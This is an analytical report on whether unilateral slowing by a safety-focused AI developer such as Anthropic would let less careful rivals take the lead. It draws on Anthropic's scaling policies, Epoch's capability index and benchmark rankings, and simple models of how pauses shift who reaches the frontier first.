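# Whether slowing a safety-focused AI developer would hand the frontier to less careful rivals

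## What exactly is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and several of them warn that such models could cause a catastrophe. They often defend their decision to keep building by arguing that if a careful company slowed down on its own, less careful ones would take the lead and everyone would be in more danger. The argument also bears on regulation, since laws can slow a company too.

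*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states the claim plainly. The policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its introduction describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and releasing models without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research or work for the public good. The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The claim is therefore a forecast of what could happen, and the introduction gives no figures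 to support it.

Anthropic restated the argument in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI models that help build their successors. The company argued that more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In Anthropic's view, a pause by one company would change which company leads and accomplish little else, but it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

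### The promise to pause, and what became of it

Anthropic had once promised something close to the opposite. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, in which more dangerous models require stricter security and stricter limits on use. The company committed to pause scaling, or to delay new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. By scaling it meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it would not use the dangers of other companies' models to excuse those of its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause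 commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic made it easier to loosen its own safety restrictions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to do so only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The conditions in the second version of its policy were much less strict. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall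 level of risk and press the US government to act.

People still dispute how firm the promise ever was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had irrevocably bound itself. Williams and Freund agree that the exit clause made every commitment conditional in principle, but fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. The policy texts partly support both sides, since the 2023 exit clause was for a rare emergency, while the later one covered a situation that ordinary competition could well produce.

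With version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and changed its default for future safeguards. The default used to be a high level, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not keep up. It is now a lower level, which Anthropic raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place.

The remaining promise to delay, in Appendix A of the policy, depends entirely on the competition. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it can do the same.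 If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but need not delay.

However, Anthropic has not committed to any delay in the situation the claim is about, in which rivals are close and careless. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the appendix. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic did not specify how many months it means by "soon" or "significant".

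This history mixes two arguments that need different evidence. The 2025 escape clause assumes that Anthropic adds little risk when others are already adding a great deal. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company goes further and argues that stopping could make things worse. Even if a company's models add little to the danger, it doesn't follow that pausing would add to it. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, its own policy requires it to report what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards. Where that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must both approve.

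### Terms, and kinds of slowing

A frontier developer is a company whose most capable models are at or near the best in the world. A near-frontier rival is close enough behind to take the lead if the leader stopped for some months. The lag is the time a follower takes to match a capability level the leader has already reached.

Developers need compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, which they measure in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of data. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A company can keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, or it can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and its maker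 cannot recall it. Even when the weights are secret, a follower can learn from the model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, at the extreme without human direction. A milder form already exists. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the problems to work on. In a standard test in which a model speeds up a small training program, Claude Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. If models speed up research this way, a developer with better models may use them to extend its lead, and a one-month delay could set it back by more than a month.

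"Slowing down" can mean very different things. A company may choose to hold back, which is called unilateral restraint if nobody else has committed to do the same. A government may also impose the delay. Since mid-2026 the industry has used the word "pacing" for limiting the speed of advance without stopping, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written essays about it.

What the company stops matters at least as much. If it delays a release, it loses sales, but its researchers can still work with the new model and its technical lead may survive. If it stops training, its lead begins to shrink. A restriction on internal use falls between the two. For example, the company might bar a new model from helping to improve later ones for a set period after training. At a company where Claude writes most of the code, that would slow research even if all its chips stayed in use.

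The claim also depends on how many developers stop. In Anthropic's policy, it is about one developer that stops while others continue. A law that binds every frontier developer in a country would prevent domestic rivals from gaining by ignoring it, but not foreign ones. If every frontier developer in the world stopped, no rival could overtake the careful one. Anthropic notes that this would be hard to verify, because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

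### The premises

For unilateral restraint by a careful leader to make the world less safe in the way Anthropic describes, roughly six things have to be true:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. Slowing costs the leader its lead.
3. Compute, money and staff move to the rivals.
4. Those rivals are less careful.
5. Who leads affects the total risk.
6. The rivals do not respond by slowing down too.

The effect of slowing down depends on how close rivals are. A leader that is *L* months ahead and pauses for *D* months stays in front as long as *D* is smaller than *L* and rivals keep their pace. A six-month pause would use up most of an eight-month lead, but would put a developer with a three-month lead behind. Anthropic's appendix applies the same logic, with the company promising to use its lead for safety and to stop when it runs out.

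Rivals may not keep to their old speed, though. If customers, investors and researchers leave the paused company for its competitors, the gap closes faster. If the competitors had been distilling the leader's models or copying its published methods, they lose a source of progress when it stops, and the gap closes more slowly. The claim doesn't require resources to move to rivals, since one with enough chips of its own could take the lead without them, but such movement affects how long the leader can pause before losing its lead.

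The claim requires the company most likely to replace the one that slows to be less careful than it. That company may be far from the most reckless firm in the industry, which is the one Anthropic's phrase about the weakest protections brings to mind. The difference in care also has to affect outcomes. If the technical problems are so hard that every developer would fail at them, or so easy that every developer would solve them, it hardly matters who arrives first.

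The easiest premise to overlook is the one about how rivals would respond. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective action problem. But a competitor might just as easily see an opening and speed up. Anthropic promises in its appendix to take more care when its competitors do, which is some evidence that developers react to one another. This influence can also lower standards, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

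### Adding up the risk

A little algebra keeps these premises apart. Let *p_i* be the chance that developer *i* is the first to reach some dangerous capability, and *r_i* the chance that it mishandles the capability if it gets there first. Total risk is then

R = Σ p_i r_i

Now one developer slows down, and the chances become *p'_i* and *r'_i*. Writing Δ for the change in each quantity, the change in total risk splits exactly into two sums:

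ΔR = Σ Δp_i r_i + Σ p'_i Δr_i

The first sum is the transfer effect, the change in risk because a different developer is now more likely to be first. The second is the response effect, the change in risk because developers behave more or less carefully after one of them slows. Anthropic's remark about the weakest protections concerns the transfer effect. Its worry that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research mostly concerns the response effect, since other companies might handle their models worse without that research.

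In an invented example, a careful firm has a 10% chance of mishandling the capability and its rival has a 15% chance. Each starts with a 50% chance of being first. When the careful firm slows, its chance of being first falls to 20% and the rival's rises to 80%.

| | Careful firm first | Its chance of mishandling | Rival first | Its chance of mishandling | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10% | 50% | 15% | 12.5% |
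| Careful firm slows, care unchanged | 20% | 10% | 80% | 15% | 14.0% |
| Careful firm slows, both take more care | 20% | 8.5% | 80% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

Risk rises by 1.5 percentage points, the 0.3 that moved times the five-point difference between the firms. The rise would be the same if the firms had started uneven. If the pause also led both firms to cut their chance of mishandling by 1.5 points, that would cancel the rise.

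The improvement needed depends heavily on which firm becomes more careful. If only the rival did, it would need to improve by about 1.9 points. If only the careful firm did, by using the pause to make its own models safer, it would need to improve by 7.5 points, because it would now have a one-in-five chance of being first. The strongest part of the case against pausing alone is that safety work counts for less at a company that has fallen behind. But the result is sensitive to the invented numbers. With a rival at 40%, the same shift in probability would add nine points, and with a rival at 11% it would add 0.3.

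The sums also assume that someone eventually reaches the capability, so they can count extra time for society to prepare only as a lower chance that the capability is mishandled. A larger simplification is that they count only the first developer. A second and a third may reach the same capability within months, and one of them may publish its model's weights. If the harm can come from any of them, it matters less who was first, and the transfer effect overstates how much slowing increases the risk. Being first matters more if the first developer can use its head start to build defences against those who follow.

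## What does it mean to lead the frontier?

A company can lead the frontier in at least six ways, and different companies may hold those leads at the same time. Anthropic argues as if there were only one lead, which would pass from a careful company to a careless one.

| A company may lead in | What depends on that lead |
|---|---|
| The best released model | What customers, criminals included, can do with AI, and whose safeguards they meet |
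| The best unreleased model | Who first holds a dangerous capability, and who can first study it and prepare defences |
| Computing power | How soon a company can train something better, and how fast it could recover from a pause |
| AI-assisted research | Whether a technical lead grows or shrinks, and who might first lose control of a model that improves itself |
| Revenue | How many chips and staff a company can pay for |
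| Influence on policy | Which safety rules governments write for everyone |

A company's chance of reaching a dangerous capability first, *p_i* in the algebra above, depends mainly on its unreleased models, computing power and AI-assisted research. Its place in the public rankings has more to do with sales and with misuse by customers. Anthropic's worry that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research is about access to models good enough to study, which does not obviously require being first in anything.

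More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released a month later. Epoch labels both figures speculative, but if they are roughly right, Grok 4 used over seven times as much computing power as GPT-5 and scored about three points lower on Epoch's index of capability.

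### How Epoch puts models on one scale

Most public claims about who is ahead rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, old and new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses an approach close to Item Response Theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

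In the current version, Epoch assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* should be about

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here *C_m* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

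Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. This works because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a benchmark is rated hard if strong models fail it, and a model is rated strong if it passes hard benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Epoch reports the average of the plausible values, with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

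The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that a five-point increase corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. If that still held, a model eight points ahead of another could handle tasks about three times as long.

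A single score also leaves out a lot. Epoch warns that a specialised model may score low even if it excels in its own field, and that developers can tune models for popular benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes the more basic objection that no single scale can reproduce the results of both people and models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. The post therefore splits capability into four skills.

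### From points to months

To compare a lead with the length of a pause, one has to turn points into time. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch found, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model of any kind. In a separate analysis, Epoch put the pace of the frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Simple division gives

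8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Yet Epoch measured the lag at four months. Even the bottom of its range for the gap, 7 points, would suggest six.

On a chart of scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between leader and follower on a given day. The lag is the horizontal distance, or how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current score. If the frontier rose in a straight line, the lag would equal the gap divided by the slope.

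Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. It redraws its benchmark scores at random many times and refits the index each time. If the follower beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch treats the two as level, even if the follower's central score is lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher central score, the lag grew from four months to six. At 14 points a year, two months is about 2.3 points, so the looser rule in effect gives the follower that many extra points.

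The remaining month probably reflects rounding and the frontier's rise in steps. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew overnight from 6.1 points to about 7.8, while the lag grew by one day. The frontier had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the lag on 23 April was 156 days, or just over five months. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year would have given a lag of more than six and a half months.

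Epoch's scores also change when it refits the index with new results. By September, the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 was 10.7 points, although neither model had changed. The 14-point pace comes from the September scores and the 8-point gap from the May scores, so dividing one by the other gives only an approximate result. Lags seem more stable than score gaps, since the November date on which the frontier passed Kimi was still the same in September.

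The time it takes to gain a given number of points also changes. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace gaining eight points would take 16 months. Epoch estimates that progress on the index became 90% faster starting in April 2024.

Four months is probably the wrong figure for a company deciding whether to pause. A follower has to close the whole gap to where the leader stopped before it can overtake. At 14 points a year, closing an eight-point gap would take about seven months, assuming that followers could keep up the frontier's earlier pace without a leader that is still advancing to learn from. The gaps between companies that keep their weights secret can be much smaller. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch found that the longest lead since then lasted only a little over three months.

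### Who is ahead depends on the test

In November 2026 the two strongest released models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked Fable first and Astra second on a composite of tests (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra led on robotics and on building interactive 3D scenes.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
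|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (composite) | 65 | 62 |
| Interactive 3D scenes, rated by people | 1271 | 1318 |
| Robotics | 75 | 79 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the same model reached 99.9% with an adapter for its provider. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special setup to reach 100%. Of the two newest models, Fable leads Astra on the standard setup, according to scores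 that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, both from November 2026. Astra passes Fable's standard score when it uses its adapter. A fair comparison of the best each can do would need a setup built for Claude as well.

A change in the mix of tests can also erase a lead. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66 on its index and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as Sol on the index when it came out, which put it roughly five points behind Fable. Later in September, Artificial Analysis replaced one test with a harder version and added another on automating office workflows. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra then tied at 53, with Sol at 47.

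Software engineering ability is probably a better indicator of the risk of recursive self-improvement than a general score. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it led Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164 and trailed it on software engineering benchmarks by 164 to 167. The split persisted in the next generation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research, but judged it bad at software engineering.

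Cost matters as well, because a company that uses AI for research will want to run many copies at once. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, and Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models had the best scores at most price levels. The company with the best model may therefore get less research out of a fixed budget than its rival.

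None of these scores shows that a model can do a researcher's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The models outsiders cannot test

All these rankings cover models that someone outside the company could test. Epoch cautions that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and it scores only models with enough public benchmark results. Its list includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, with no ECI. Public indexes therefore can't show the size of the gap between a company's internal and released models, or which company's gap is larger.

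In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was not available to the public. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 ranked first in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), nearly five points ahead of any other company's model, even though its safeguards passed flagged requests to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5. Fable 5's score probably understated what Anthropic's own staff could do with the underlying model, at least in science, but nobody outside the company could say by how much.

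Delays before release distort the measured lag too. Suppose the leader keeps each new model in-house for three months and the follower for one. If the follower's releases trail the leader's by four months, its technology trails by six. In general, the true lag is the lag between releases plus the leader's holding time minus the follower's. A company that holds its models longer than its rivals do, whether for safety testing or secrecy, will therefore look less advanced relative to them than it is.

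This makes the rankings a poor guide to who would lead after a pause. A rival with a finished model in reserve could release it within days of the announcement and seem to have overtaken the leader because of the pause, even though it had done the work months before. A leader that stopped only its releases would fall in the public rankings even if it kept its technical lead. Predicting the outcome would require knowing which models each company has in-house, how much of its research those models do, and whether the pause covers internal use.

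A company can therefore lose first place on one measure and keep it on another that matters for safety. In September 2026 Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the ECI but still led on Epoch's software engineering score, which is closer to the skill that could speed up AI research. A rival taking the lead in unreleased models or in AI-assisted research would matter far more, and that could happen without changing who tops the public rankings.

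## How many developers could take the lead, and how soon?

In late 2026 three American companies were within about two months of one another: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. In August, two more, Elon Musk's xAI and Facebook's owner Meta, were five or six months behind the leader.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the Epoch Capabilities Index standings for 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which was at least seven weeks old by then. Epoch's linear trend for the frontier was about 167 on that date, which would put Google one month behind. Seven weeks is probably the safer estimate of Google's lag, since the trend comes from an earlier fit of the index.

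Google looked further behind on the other main index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Gemini 4 Argon at 50, which put Argon behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Coding and office work make up half of that index, and coding had been Google's weak point all year. Google had caught up on at least one newer test. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

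The table gives the best dated comparison for xAI and Meta, using Epoch AI's scores for the strongest model each company had released by 13 August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months since the frontier passed that score | Months to close the gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 | 5 |
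| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 | 6 |

The last column matters more for a pause. The next American developer, Thinking Machines, was far behind Meta. It scored 150.2 and would have needed about 11 months, and the chipmaker Nvidia would have needed about 17. Chinese companies have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model in August.

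The longer the pause, the more of these companies count as near-frontier rivals. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That is right for a pause of a month or two, but for a six-month pause there are at least five American contenders. The field looks even closer in public votes. On the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic at 1,503 points in March, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. Under the chess-style formula behind such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people prefer its answer about 53% of the time. But these votes are a poor guide to which model could speed up AI research, because they measure what people like in a short answer.

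### Who has led, and for how long

The lead has changed often, and the same company has usually been the one gaining or losing it. The following list uses release dates and scores from Epoch's September data, with the last row extended using Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

| Company in first place | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 days |
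| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 days |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 days |
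| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | September 2026 | about 3 months |

The lead has changed companies ten times, most recently in September, when GPT-6 Astra took first place. OpenAI held the lead for 86% of the time up to June 2026, and whenever it lost the lead in that period, it regained it within 12 weeks.

Some of these changes in the lead depend on very small score differences. In an earlier fit of its index, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, so OpenAI still led in June. In the September fit, Fable was ahead by 0.8 points. Anthropic's three months in the lead depend on that difference, which is far smaller than the margin of error on either score. The choice of index can also change which developer leads. In February, Google led on Artificial Analysis's index while OpenAI led on Epoch's.

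Epoch counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. That figure understates how long companies led, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. A company considering a pause needs to know how long another company would take to match its model. In Epoch's September data, this took between 16 and 352 days, with a median of 96. A typical leader could therefore have stopped releasing models for about three months before a rival caught up, assuming the rival didn't change its pace in response.

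### Falling behind and coming back

Google is the clearest recent example of a developer losing the lead. In February, its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported that running the tests cost $892, compared with $2,486 for Opus. Even then, Gemini trailed Claude on agent tasks, in which a model carries out work in many steps.

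In May, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) cites a mid-July Bloomberg report that the model's coding fell short of Google's own goals and that changing the training data to fix it had produced disappointing results. Dias adds that Google released several smaller models but had still not released 3.5 Pro in late September. On a call with investors in July, chief executive Sundar Pichai named coding as an area to improve and looked ahead to the next generation of models, according to *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026).

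Between February and mid-August, Google's best score on Epoch's index rose by 2.5 points while the frontier rose by 6.3. Gemini 4 then cut Google's lag from five months to less than two. Part of that jump reflects the timing of releases, because the August score belongs to a small, cheap model and Google was probably further along internally than its releases suggested.

Meta fell much further behind. Its Llama 3.1 was one point off the lead in July 2024, but Llama 4 was more than 11 points off in April 2025. Meta then reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory. By the time it released Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4, the frontier had been past Llama 4's level for almost 19 months. Muse Spark cut that lag to under five months in a single release.

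xAI slipped less, and its decline is harder to explain. Grok 4 was within a point of the lead in July 2025, and Grok 4.6 was six points behind in August 2026. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked xAI third in July 2026, ahead of Google, and found that Grok 4.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a small fraction of the price.

All three have plenty of chips. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked Google first for computing power among the five American developers, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be why they survived a bad year. It also makes a poor rank at one time weak evidence that a company is out of contention, and anyone planning a pause would be unwise to count on today's gap to Meta or xAI lasting.

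### What a pause does to the order

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, would reach some level of capability at months 0, 2, 4 and 8. If A alone pauses for three months, it arrives at month 3. B still arrives at month 2, so B takes the lead and the frontier reaches that level two months later than it would have.

If A and B both pause for three months, A arrives at month 3, C at month 4 and B at month 5. A still leads, and the frontier is delayed by three months. B drops from second to third, which gives it a reason to refuse to pause, especially since it would have taken the lead if A had paused alone.

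In general, let *t₁* be the month in which the leader would arrive and *tₖ₊₁* the month in which the best developer outside the pause would. If the top *k* developers all pause for *D* months, then

delay to the frontier = min(D, tₖ₊₁ − t₁)

One developer pausing alone therefore delays the frontier by at most the gap to the next developer, however long the pause lasts. For the schedule of developers A to D, the delay in months is as follows.

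| Length of pause | A alone | A and B | A, B and C | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The limit applies to the combined delay from all of A's pauses. If A pauses for three months this year and three months next year, and everyone else keeps pace, the frontier is still only two months late, because B takes the lead during the first pause and its progress sets the date from then on. A pause by B alone doesn't delay the frontier, but it doubles A's lead from two months to four, so a follower's restraint can reduce what the leader loses by pausing.

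Based on the August figures, Anthropic could have delayed the released frontier by about a month on its own. If OpenAI had joined, the limit would have been between four and five months, set by how far behind Google and Moonshot were. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were level, so a pause by only one of them would not have delayed the released frontier, and a pause by both would have delayed it by a month or two at most. Google's recovery alone had cut the delay the two could achieve together by more than half.

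These sums assume that rivals keep their old speed, and that release dates show when each company first had the capability.

### Why the number of rivals matters

Every extra rival tends to narrow the gap behind the leader, so a lone pause achieves less. If *n* developers are equally good and their arrival dates fall at random over a period of *T* months, the average gap between the earliest and the next is

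T ÷ (n + 1)

Over a 12-month period, that is four months with two developers, two months with five and little more than one with nine.

Extra rivals also shrink the part that any one developer plays. Take a firm that has a chance *p* of being first to a dangerous capability, and suppose it stops for good, with the others dividing its chance in proportion to their own. Total risk then changes by

ΔR = p × (r_rivals − r_own)

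where *r_rivals* is the average rival's chance of mishandling the capability, weighted by how likely each is to be first, and *r_own* is the firm's own. Suppose again that a careful firm has a 10% chance of mishandling it and its rivals 15%. With two equal firms, the careful one's exit adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. With five it adds one point, and with ten only half a point.

A crowded field weakens both the case for pausing alone and the case against it, because the delay a pause can cause and the harm it can do by changing who leads shrink at nearly the same rate. A company with many close rivals can't easily argue both that its pause would be futile because of them and that its presence at the front makes the world much safer. Anthropic's argument is strongest when it has one close rival that is far less careful and several more a long way back.

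The formula ignores the pressure that rivals put on one another. When one of two close competitors withdraws, the other may have room to slow down and test its models for longer. But if three other companies are close behind, the withdrawal hardly changes its position. The field in late 2026 was between these two cases. If Anthropic had stopped in October, Google would have been a month or two behind OpenAI, which would have given OpenAI time for some extra testing but not for a long halt.

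### Do lost months compound?

All this assumes that a three-month pause costs three months, which may not hold once AI models do much of the research.

In November 2026 METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons (the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time) were doubling about every 3.6 months. Three months of progress at that pace multiplies the horizon by

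2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8

The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. A company three months behind would be at about 15.

If two companies follow the same capability curve three months apart, the follower stays three months behind, even if the curve gets steeper as the models improve. Fast doubling therefore does not by itself turn a three-month delay into a longer one, but it does widen the difference in capability. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead means the leader's horizon is 1.8 times the follower's. If AI research sped up until horizons doubled every month, the same lead would mean a horizon eight times as long. The leader could then do much more with those three months, whether beneficial or harmful.

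The lag itself will grow only if being ahead gives a company something its rivals can't get a few months later. One plausible candidate is money, since the company with the best model attracts customers and can spend what they pay on chips and on running more copies of its own models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. As research depends more on paying for AI labour, a company that loses income during a pause may struggle to regain its old speed. The other plausible candidate is secrecy, since a company can keep its best model for its own researchers and leave rivals able to buy only weaker ones.

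The same facts also support the argument that followers catch up faster. Most of this AI labour is on sale, so a company that is behind can often use the leader's latest public model, or one nearly as good, to work on its own code. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has. A follower can therefore buy today's best research help for much less next year, and it can learn from the leader's results which goals are achievable.

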